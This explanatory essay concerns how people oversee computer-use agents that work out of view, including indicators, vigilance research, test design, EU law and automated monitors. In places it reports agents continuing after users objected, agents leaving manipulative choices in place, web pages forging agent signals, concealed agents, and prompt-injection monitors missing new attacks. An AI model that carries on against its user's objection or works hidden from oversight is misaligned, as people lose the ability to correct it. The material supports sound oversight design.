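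Checking once per invoice makes more sense. After pressing Save, Cua opens the list of saved entries and looks for invoice 40. It needs to do this even if it has confirmed every field, because the program can still reject the completed form.

Checking the screen before retrying also prevents duplicates. When Cua can't confirm an action, it may suggest trying another method, such as bringing the window to the front. Retrying is harmless when filling in a field, since the second attempt just replaces the value. But if the first click on Save worked, a second click may enter the same invoice twice. Cua advises observing the screen again after any result other than "confirmed".

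So the activity sign, which responds to delivered input, has to be separate from the count of saved invoices.

### What macOS, Windows and Chrome show

The operating system could be a good source of the activity indicator because it runs beneath all the programs involved, but its existing indicators mainly show when recording is taking place.

| | When software captures the screen | When software operates another program |
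|---|---|---|
| macOS | An icon in the menu bar | No general sign |
| Windows | A yellow border around the captured window or display, with some capture methods | No general sign |
| Chrome | A mark on a tab that someone is sharing or recording | A bar across the window when an extension uses the debugging interface; a glow and a badge for Chrome's own agent |

The recording signs on macOS and Windows don't distinguish an agent from a video call or an ordinary screen recorder. Whether they appear also depends on how the software works. On Windows, older capture methods don't produce the yellow border, and a program can request its removal. When the border does appear, it may surround the accounting form, so a report that covers the form will also cover the border. An agent that works only from the accessibility tree doesn't need to capture the screen, so the recording signs may not appear.

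Browser agents often work through Chrome's debugging interface, so it helps that Chrome's debugging bar names the extension using it. But developers' tools trigger the same bar. Only the glow and badge specifically indicate an agent, and they appear only for Google's own agent.

The names in the system's settings can also be misleading. On macOS, an agent usually needs Screen Recording permission to see the display and Accessibility permission to click and type. Anthropic tells people who use Claude from the command line to look for their terminal app in the Screen Recording list. Someone who searches the list for "Claude" may conclude that Claude has no access. With Cua, the permissions belong to its own driver app, whichever agent is using it. Either entry shows which program has the permission, but not which agent is active or what it is doing.

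Microsoft introduced agent workspace in 2025 as an experimental feature of Windows 11. The agent works in a separate Windows session under its own account, so Windows can use the account to tell the agent's actions from the user's instead of guessing from the input. This makes the account a much better basis for an indicator than a recording border. But because the agent's session is separate, the user still needs an indicator on their own desktop.

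### Signs that a web page can imitate

A web page can draw almost anything inside its own area, including a glowing frame, a second pointer or a notice that the agent has finished. This lets it imitate the agent's indicators without breaking into the agent's software. A false "finished" notice could stop someone from checking on an agent that was still working, and a false question could look like the agent's own request for approval.

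The best protection against fake indicators is to put the real ones where a page cannot draw, such as in the browser's toolbar or the system's menu bar. An indicator that overlaps both the toolbar and the page is harder to imitate than one entirely inside the page. A full-screen page can draw anywhere on the display, so the agent could leave full-screen mode before it asks a question.

A secret picture or colour that the user chooses in advance doesn't protect people who carry on when it is missing, as almost all the bank customers did. Approval should depend on something the page cannot supply, such as a button in the browser's own window. If a user clicks an imitation of that button without noticing the forgery, they may be confused, but the agent's software receives no approval and the action stays blocked.

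### Choosing who draws the indicator

A designer can settle the source of each sign in the following order:

1. List every route by which the agent can read or change something. For the invoices, these are screenshots, the accessibility interface, mouse and keyboard events, and the mail connector.
2. For each route, find the component that every action has to pass through, and let it switch the sign on. This may be the input software for the accounting form and the program that holds the mail connection for the connector.
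3. Use the operating system's or browser's own sign where it identifies the agent. Where it shows only a recording, add a sign that names the agent and the program it is using.
4. Place the sign outside any area that a web page or the agent itself can draw on, and make sure that other windows can't cover it.
5. Block the action if the sign fails to appear.
6. Take the progress count from a fresh look at the result, such as the list of saved invoices, and never from the model's report or the number of clicks.
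7. Cause each failure on purpose. Crash the agent application, silence notifications, cover the form and disconnect the mail account. In each case, the display should change to a visible "unknown" or "stopped" within a few seconds. If it stays green or goes blank, a different component should draw it.

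## Testing whether people catch the agent's errors

An indicator can appear at the right moment, in a place no web page can imitate, and the user may still miss a wrong amount that the agent enters in the accounts. To find out how often that happens, a designer has to test the indicator with people, let the agent make mistakes and count how many they catch. Research on people who supervise machines explains why they often catch few, and which test conditions would make the count misleadingly high.

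### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem in process plants and cockpits. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to check that the machine does it properly. The computer is faster and takes more into account, so the person can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The invoice agent is slow enough to follow, but following all 1,000 actions would take the writer the same 100 minutes and save no work.

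Making people record what they see doesn't help much. Bainbridge noted that operators who keep a log "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that can't find a tax number fails obviously if it leaves the field empty, but not if it fills in a plausible number.

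Even a motivated person can't watch a quiet display reliably for long. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was trying to explain why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar. In the test he devised, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within 15 minutes.

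According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it. Mackworth also found that urging people to pay attention had no effect, so an instruction such as "Please supervise the agent carefully" will probably achieve very little.

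Researchers disagree about what causes the decrement. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one when unsure, or stop looking for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which only reluctance and lapses of attention reliably predicted the decrement. If lapses are the main problem, larger digits on the accounting form won't help someone who has stopped looking at it, but a scheduled check might.

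Unlike Mackworth's airmen, the report writer has something else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied that situation with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. In four 30-minute sessions, each person steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and had to catch any that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

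After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. So a test in which people only watch an agent will measure something close to their best performance, and they are unlikely to do as well while writing a report.

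Bainbridge advised against making a system fail more often to keep people alert, because people stop trusting a system that fails a lot. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

Even after noticing a failure, people who have been supervising a task often struggle to take it over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested it with a navigation task in which an expert system (software that applies experts' rules) gave people varying amounts of help. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. How much control they had kept beforehand made a major difference. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) followed up by examining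 intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator involved in part of the work.

Slides from SA Technologies distinguish between detecting that the system has failed and understanding what state it is in. Understanding its state takes time. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who is writing a paragraph when a warning about invoice 87 appears has no such time to prepare, so a test should measure how long people take to fix an error as well as how long they take to notice it.

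### People supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly studied supervision of computer-use agents in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 shopping, social media and video websites, each with a different dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data.

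Six agents first ran on the sites without supervision. Some noticed a trap but didn't avoid it. Two of these mentioned the ticked box in their reasoning but left it ticked because unticking it wasn't part of the task. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns and stopping to ask the user at the other five.

Then 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns.

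| Dark pattern | Operator unsupervised | People alone avoided it | People supervising avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | Stopped to ask | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | Stopped to ask | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | Stopped to ask | 25% | 50% |
| Account registration that only seems compulsory | Stopped to ask | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information disguised | Stopped to ask | 20% | 33% |
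| Extra item slipped into the basket | Avoided it | 70% | 100% |
| The other ten patterns, on average | Avoided them | 92% | 98% |

Average avoidance across all 16 patterns rose from 72% to 85% with supervision. Tang and colleagues write that it improved in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates they list show ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. Each rate comes from roughly a dozen people or fewer, so a difference for any one pattern may be due to chance.

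The averages make the result look more encouraging than it is, because supervisors usually had nothing to catch on the 11 patterns that Operator avoided by itself. On the five where it left the decision to the user, asking helped, but avoidance still averaged only 54%, compared with 33% for people working alone.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Four people said they had looked only at the item the agent chose, and another said they never saw the alternatives. The screen showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing an action while doing so, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. An agent cursor could have the same effect by drawing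 people's attention to one field while the mistake is in another.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about catching errors. The supervisors watched recordings of Operator, and letting the video run counted as approval, whereas the real agent would have waited for an answer. People also often avoided a pattern by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. That counted as a success, but a user who reacted the same way while the agent was handling the invoices might stop it when nothing was wrong.

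### Silent faults in finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves, so they knew which ones people missed. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one function, visibly broken for another and silently faulty for the third. Visibly broken code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. Silently faulty code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

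People readily identified the visible failures. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. The rate was 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained (79%), people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

One fault could easily occur in the invoice job. The function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each of the silent faults.

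| What the person did | Cases, out of 71 | Equivalent for an invoice of 480.00 saved as 4,800.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 | Looks at the saved entry |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | Looks at the amount, not just whether an entry exists |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 | Opens the original invoice beside the entry |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | Sees that the figures differ |
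| Fixed it | 26 | Corrects the entry |

Two more people fixed a fault by another route, bringing the total to 28. The drop between the first two rows is by far the largest. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 cases they only reran an example or asked the agent to review its own code. In five others they had the evidence on the screen and misread it. An indicator that only prompts people to check would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. Showing the invoice beside the entry does the second and third steps for them.

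People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### From code review to a shared screen

The 39% is not a reliable forecast for invoices. Finding a fault in code takes skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Almost anyone can compare two amounts, but the writer also has a report to finish, and the accounting form clears after every Save. The programmers had only one job, and the code stayed where it was until they had finished with it.

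People probably go wrong in similar ways on a shared screen. A passed check reassured the programmers much as "87 of 200 saved" might reassure the writer, though neither is good evidence that the content is right. The difficulty of each error matters on a screen too. People fixed 75% of the refund faults but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times, so a designer who happened to plant easy errors could make any indicator look good.

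Records of real work also suggest that people catch few of the errors agents make. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments run by a person and several AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. Other agents often found an error first, so the person might have caught more without them. Agents tended to diagnose faults from code and logs, while the person could see when a result made no physical sense. Similarly, a bookkeeper who knows that a supplier never charges more than 600.00 could notice that a larger amount is wrong, as long as the amount is visible.

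### Planting errors in a realistic job

A designer could use the following test to find out whether a new indicator that shows each invoice beside the completed form works better than a plain count of saved invoices.

1. **Give people other work that has a score.** They might correct a text with a known number of mistakes. The pay should depend on both jobs, so that nobody can do well by ignoring one of them.
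2. **Let the job run for at least an hour, and plant nothing in the first 30 minutes.** Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the flight simulator. An hour covers 120 invoices.
3. **Script the agent.** Everyone then sees the same errors at the same points. The scripted agent must also respond when someone stops it, takes over or corrects a field, which a recording can't do.
4. **Plant few errors, of different kinds.** Four would be enough: an amount in the Tax field, a misread digit, an invoice entered twice and a refund entered as a charge.
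5. **Add some correct entries that look wrong.** A genuine invoice for 4,800.00 from a supplier who usually charges 480.00 will show whether people now stop the agent without good reason.
6. **Assign people to the two indicators at random, and use the same errors with both.**

Planting more errors yields more data but can inflate the results, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did. A test with an error in every second invoice would therefore make both indicators look more effective than they are. It would also teach people to check constantly, as they did in the Sidekick experiment.

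### Six things to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted errors that the person identified, divided by all planted errors |
| Time to detection | From the moment of the error to the person's first response to it |
| False interventions | Correct entries that the person stopped or changed, divided by all correct entries |
| Knowledge of the mode | Correct answers about what the agent is doing and where typing will go |
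| Attribution | Changes that the person correctly ascribes to themselves or to the agent |
| Cost to the other work | The score on the other job, compared with the score under the old indicator |

A detection rate means little without the rate of false interventions. Someone who stops the agent at every invoice catches all the errors. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers have used since the early 1960s, separates the ability to tell right from wrong entries from the readiness to intervene. Its measure of the ability is

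d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false intervention rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose people with the old indicator catch 45% of the errors and wrongly stop 5% of the correct entries. Then d′ is −0.13 + 1.65, or 1.52. If people with the new indicator catch 70% but wrongly stop 16%, d′ is again 1.52. They have become more suspicious without getting any better at recognising an error, and in a job with 116 correct invoices they would stop about 19 of them instead of six. That may be worthwhile before a payment, but a line of text urging caution might have had the same effect. As Klein and Feltmate point out, someone who simply stops looking produces fewer detections and fewer false alarms, so a test should also log when people looked at the form.

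Average detection times can mislead because they leave out everyone who never noticed the error. Suppose 45 people out of 100 catch an error with the old indicator, after 40 seconds on average. With the new one, the same 45 people are just as quick, and 25 others catch it after three minutes. The average rises to 90 seconds although nobody has become slower. A better measure is how many people caught the error within one minute, within five minutes, and before the suppliers were paid.

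Those deadlines matter because errors spread. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected real incidents in which people noticed errors too late. In one, the software company Lovable's agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out, and more than 170 applications went online with the flaw. In 25 of 42 failed interventions with less autonomous agents, the user objected but the agent carried on or did more of the same. A test should therefore record both when the user first responds and when the agent actually stops.

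Testing attribution requires participants to make some changes to the accounts themselves. At the end, the experimenter can show them 20 entries, half of them their own, and ask who made each one. The experimenter should score the two halves separately, since a person who credits everything to the agent would get all of the agent's half right. The X-ray teams logged who introduced, found and fixed each error, and the same three columns would suit this test. They also logged the person's own errors, which were mostly slips, misread statuses and poor estimates.

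An indicator is worth having if it saves more time on repairs than it takes from the person's other work. If a missed error takes 20 minutes to repair, catching an extra quarter of the errors saves an average of five minutes per error. If the indicator also slows the person's other work by four minutes in a 100-minute job, it would save a net one minute at one error per job and 16 minutes at four.

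### Freezing the screen to ask about the mode

People can catch every wrong amount and still type into the wrong window. To test mode awareness, the experimenter can borrow a method that Endsley developed for simulators, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The simulation freezes at a moment nobody expects, the displays go blank, and the person answers a few questions. The experimenter then compares the answers with the recorded state of the system. For a shared screen, the questions might be:

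- What is the agent doing at this moment?
- If you pressed a letter key now, where would the letter appear?
- What will happen in the next minute if you do nothing?

The questions cover what the person has perceived, what they think it means and what they expect to happen next, which are the usual levels of situation awareness. A person might know that the agent is "waiting" but expect it to continue by itself, and only the question about what they expect would reveal that.

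Freezing at purely random times makes the results look too good. If the agent spends 90% of the job working in the background, a participant who always answers "in the background" will score 90% without looking at the indicator. The experimenter should schedule the same number of freezes in each mode, including rare ones such as paused and acting in the foreground.

The freezes also change what they measure, because interruptions restore vigilance. Someone who has just answered questions about the agent will probably watch it more closely for a while. The experimenter can save the freezes until after the last planted error or use a separate group of people for them.

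Blanking the screen tests what people remember, which is a harsh standard for an indicator they are supposed to glance at. Testers can instead leave the screen visible and time how long people take to answer. If people need eight seconds to work out where their typing will go, the indicator contains the information but doesn't convey it quickly enough to keep their next keystroke from going to the wrong place.

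### How many people the test needs

Small tests can easily miss a large improvement. Suppose the old indicator lets people catch 45% of errors and the designer hopes for 70% with the new one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the indicators were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of finding the difference if it is real. With these figures,

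n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0625 ≈ 57.4

which rounds up to 58 people per group, or 116 in all. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 61 per group. With 15 people per group, the test would detect this improvement only about 30% of the time. Smaller improvements need far more people. To tell 45% from 55%, each group would need 389.

The formula assumes one planted error per person. Planting four errors per person gives more data, but less than four times as much, because a careful person tends to catch several and a careless one few. The usual correction multiplies the required number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With four errors and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the test needs 28 people per group rather than the 15 it would need if the results were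 independent.

People may also catch later errors more easily because the earlier ones have made them more alert. The designer can analyse the first error each person encounters separately to see whether the result holds. For the same reason, it's risky to let each person try both indicators. In the coding study, the detection rate nearly doubled between rounds without any change to the display, so an indicator that was always tested second would have seemed to cause the improvement. If people do use both, half should start with one and half with the other.

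Even if all 58 people in a test notice that the agent is about to pay a supplier twice, the true miss rate could be as high as 5%.

### Why confidence can't stand in for detection

How far people say they trust the agent, or how sure they are that the invoices are right, is a very poor guide to whether they caught its errors, though it is much easier to measure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, average confidence in the second round was 4.22 out of 5 when people had fixed the silent fault and 3.94 when they had missed it. Average confidence was 4.08 on the task in which only 8% succeeded. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a better-organised trace raised confidence with no meaningful effect on accuracy, so a designer who measured only confidence would have counted it as an improvement.

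Asking people how thoroughly they checked works somewhat better. The programmers rated their checking 4.14 for the faults they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves highly were not the ones who checked most.

Neither eye-tracking glasses nor a watch that recorded heartbeat and breathing reliably distinguished the faults the programmers caught from those they missed. Time on the task and the share of it spent not typing were more informative. The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault, 62% of it not typing, compared with 5.8 minutes and 43% where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking during the pauses. Pauses would be harder to interpret on a shared screen, since a writer who stops typing may be checking an invoice or looking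 for a better word.

Confidence ratings are still worth collecting alongside the detection rate, especially from people who missed an error. Someone who missed a wrong amount but feels unsure may check again before the suppliers are paid, while someone who feels certain has no reason to.

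## Whether background operation undermines human oversight

In most of these experiments, people who missed an error could have seen it, because the work was on a screen in front of them. When an agent works in a covered window, people can't see its errors unless the designer provides another way to notice them. This suggests an argument against any background operation, but one that is much stronger for some kinds of unseen work than for others.

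### Unseen, unannounced and hidden

An agent can work out of view and still show that it is working. Suppose a person is writing a report in a window that covers the accounting form where the agent is entering invoices, and a line in the corner of the screen reads "87 of 200, last saved 20 seconds ago". The writer can't see invoice 87 but knows that the agent is running and where to look.

An agent can also work out of view without any signal, usually because nobody thought to add one. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects for personal AI agents, some built as assistants and some as companions. In these systems, a timer can start the model while the user is away, and the model then selects an action, such as revising its notes about the user or sending a message. Programmers set this behavior in code, prompts and default settings,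 which a user cannot see by talking to the agent.

Concealment is different because someone is deliberately hiding the agent's work from the user. An employer might run an agent on staff computers with the agent cursor switched off, or an attacker might install a hidden agent. Signals in the agent's own application don't protect against this, since whoever is hiding the work can switch them off. Only a component outside that person's control, such as the operating system, could reveal the work.

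An agent's work can be visible to some people but not others. For example, the computer's owner may be following the agent's progress on a phone while a colleague at the next desk sees only a locked screen.

### What effective oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

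| Condition | What the person needs | Effect of moving the invoice agent into the background |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Little, if the stop key works and entries remain editable |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it | A large loss, unless signals supply the knowledge |
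| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the job | Mixed: no dull watching, but the report takes the writer's attention |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, weighed against other interests | The writer also wants to finish the report |

A person has causal power only if they can actually change what the agent does. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a pseudo-option. A Stop button that takes effect only after the agent has finished its batch comes close to this, because the invoice is already in the accounts by then. The writer can have enough epistemic access without knowing about 999 of the agent's actions, provided they learn about the one that matters.

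Sterz and colleagues intentionally leave open how much knowledge or power their conditions require, because the answer varies with the setting. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so moving an agent into the background can weaken oversight without ending it.

Dull work affects an overseer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander, and they count that oversight as ineffective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to giving overseers a stimulating task and some autonomy. Forcing the writer to watch the agent process 200 invoices would therefore protect one condition for effective oversight while weakening self-control, which is another.

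According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. It follows that a writer who had no way of knowing about a wrong payment isn't morally responsible for it, even if their name is on the account. People seem to feel this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, those who were given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

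### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
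- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These requirements don't oblige anyone to watch each action. An agent working out of sight could comply if its signals let a person monitor it, while an unintelligible display could make even a visible agent fail. Whether an agent stops in a "safe state" is a useful test for background work. For example, an agent that stops halfway through entering an invoice in a form hidden behind another window has not stopped in a safe state if the next person to open the form saves the incomplete invoice.

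Sterz and colleagues found that the list fits their first three conditions well but contains little that corresponds to the condition of fitting intentions. They also criticise it as a loose collection that mixes specific demands with vague ones. For example, it covers understanding a system's output but doesn't mention its input. That omission matters for the invoices, because nobody can tell whether 4,800.00 is correct without seeing the invoice.

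Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two groups. The first is AI in products, such as toys and medical devices, that EU law requires an outside body to assess before sale. The second is AI intended for particular purposes in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Copying supplier invoices is not one of those purposes. An agent in a benefits office could be covered, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* lists deciding who is eligible for public assistance as a high-risk use.

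Article 14 does not apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies it from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for the products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies replace the models in their agents every few months, so whether an existing agent has to comply will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

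For most desktop agents, then, the law doesn't settle whether they may work unseen.

### The argument against unseen work

The case against background operation has three premises:

1. A person can intervene in time only if they know in time that something is wrong.
2. Users have had this knowledge because they could see the agent work.
3. Background operation takes the work out of their sight.

If all three are true, background operation leaves users unable to intervene in time.

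The first premise is nearly right. Software can pause an agent without the user knowing, but somebody still has to decide what happens next. How soon the user must learn of a mistake depends on what "in time" means. Sterz and colleagues count both stopping a running system and reversing a faulty decision as oversight. If the company pays its suppliers at five o'clock and the writer can edit an entry until then, learning of the mistake at four is early enough. But even a ten-second delay is too long if the program pays each supplier as soon as the agent presses Save.

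The second premise overstates how much oversight people had when agents ran in the foreground. An agent that takes over the whole desktop is visible, but its user can't do other work there and so has a reason to leave. Someone who goes to lunch sees none of what the agent does, whereas someone writing a report while an agent runs in the background is at least still at the computer. People also learn about work from its results, as when a bookkeeper finds that two totals disagree.

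Watching the agent work can still help people oversee it. Alerts cover only the problems their designer foresaw, but a person who sees the work may notice others, such as the wrong company's name at the top of the accounting form.

The third premise is true of an agent whose designers have added no way to show its work. If the agent's window is uncovered or a thumbnail of it stays on top, the user can still see some of the work, but the view is often too small or too brief for them to notice a wrong digit.

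The argument therefore holds for work that is concealed or not signalled, but it holds for signalled work only if the signals don't give users what they need in time to act on it. The premises also leave out an indirect effect. Because background agents don't occupy the screen, people can give them longer jobs and run several at once, so more work depends on whatever oversight remains.

### Three defences of background work

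Background operation can weaken oversight, even though its defenders can cite strong evidence that people miss many errors while watching. Someone who catches 40% of errors loses a substantial safeguard if that figure falls to zero. People are also much better at noticing obvious failures, such as an error message that fills the form, and would likely catch these if the window weren't covered.

Seeing the work may also help people stay able to judge it. Chou and colleagues use "cognitive debt" to describe how developers who leave the programming to agents gradually lose the understanding they need to explain and maintain a project. A bookkeeper who sees only "200 of 200 saved" could likewise lose the sense of what each supplier usually charges.

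Another defence of background operation is that alerts and records can partly replace watching the agent work. Full visibility was never available anyway. Chou and colleagues cite Passi's argument that showing all of an agent's activity is infeasible, and that what is useful to see depends on the user, the task and the context. The writer needs each invoice compared with its entry and doesn't need to see 1,000 clicks. But someone has to read the records for them to help, and alerts only catch faults that their designer anticipated.

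The most ambitious defence of background operation is that software can watch the agent continuously, without breaks or lapses in attention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check for its internal tests that detects when a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The check blocks the action before it runs, which is faster than a person reading a screen could act, then ends the task and alerts a human.

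OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report, describes a monitor that paused the browser agent when it detected a possible prompt injection. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. At that rate, it would wrongly pause the invoice agent about three times in every 1,000 harmless screens, and if the user was away, the agent would stay paused until they returned.

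The 99% applies to attacks that OpenAI's testers had already devised. The figure was 79% on attacks newly discovered during one testing session, and OpenAI raised it to 99% within a day. A company can therefore improve such a check quickly, but a high score only measures performance on attacks already known. When any automated check raises an alarm, a person still has to understand the problem and decide what to do.

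In the projects that Feng and colleagues examined, limits held more reliably when code enforced them than when a prompt did. A rule about emailing suppliers is therefore more likely to hold if the mail program enforces it than if it appears only in the agent's instructions.

### How long a mistake lasts

The disagreement becomes easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the agent starts putting every amount in the Tax field. The user checks every T minutes and has a chance p of noticing the mistake at each check. On average the mistake begins halfway between two checks, so the next one comes after T/2 minutes. The user needs 1/p checks on average, and each one after the first adds another T minutes. The mean delay is therefore

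T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If a person checks every ten minutes and has an even chance of noticing a problem at each check, the average delay before they notice it is 10 × (2 − 0.5), or 15 minutes. The agent enters 30 invoices in that time.

| Time between checks | Delay if p = 0.25 | Delay if p = 0.5 | Delay if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
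| 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 15 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 105 minutes | 45 minutes | 18.3 minutes |

Doubling the chance that the user notices a problem at each check always shortens the delay slightly more than doubling how often they check, without interrupting the user more often. Improving what the user sees at each check, for instance by putting the invoice next to the entry, is therefore better than sending more reminders to look.

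The formula also shows why a bare progress count is inadequate. If the display shows only "87 of 200", users have almost no chance of noticing an amount in the wrong field, however often they look, so the delay lasts at least until the job ends.

The formula rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that each check is an independent chance to notice a mistake, but a user who has mistaken the Tax field for the Amount field once will probably do so again. If half of all mistakes are obvious at every check and the rest are never noticeable, p averages 0.5, but the user finds only half of the mistakes, however often they check. The second assumption is that the mistake is still visible at the next check. That is true if the agent keeps confusing two fields, but a single wrong amount disappears when the form clears.

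Alerts, pauses and drafts reduce the damage in different ways. Suppose software compares the totals every ten minutes and catches this kind of mistake 90% of the time.

| Arrangement | Mean time until the agent stops | Average number of wrong entries in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The user checks every ten minutes and notices half the time | 15 minutes | 30 |
| The software alerts the user, who stops the agent two minutes later | 8.1 minutes | 16 |
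| The software pauses the agent as soon as it finds the mistake | 6.1 minutes | 12 |
| The software also keeps entries as drafts until the totals match | 6.1 minutes | About 1 |

In the last arrangement, usually no wrong entries get through. About one time in ten, the comparison fails at first and a batch with around ten wrong entries gets through. Although this agent works entirely out of sight, it does far less damage than one whose user looks at the form every ten minutes.

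The time needed to fix each wrong entry depends on how easily it can be reversed. At a minute per correction, the 30 wrong entries in the first arrangement take half an hour to fix. If the program had already paid the suppliers, and sorting out each payment took 20 minutes of calls and letters, the same 15-minute delay would lead to ten hours of work.

### Watch mode and locked use

OpenAI has built two products that treat an absent user in opposite ways.

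Operator, released in January 2025, had a watch mode for websites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services. According to OpenAI, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning. An example warning for Gmail offers the choices "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

Codex's locked use feature, announced in May 2026, lets people send tasks from a phone to a Mac that has locked itself. The owner has to turn this feature on. When a task needs an app, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac and covers every display so nobody nearby can see the desktop. Before each unlock, the software checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted task. If someone touches the keyboard or pointer, the Mac locks again, and Codex can't unlock it until the owner has unlocked it by hand.

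| | Operator's watch mode | Codex's locked use |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | At the page | Usually elsewhere, with a phone |
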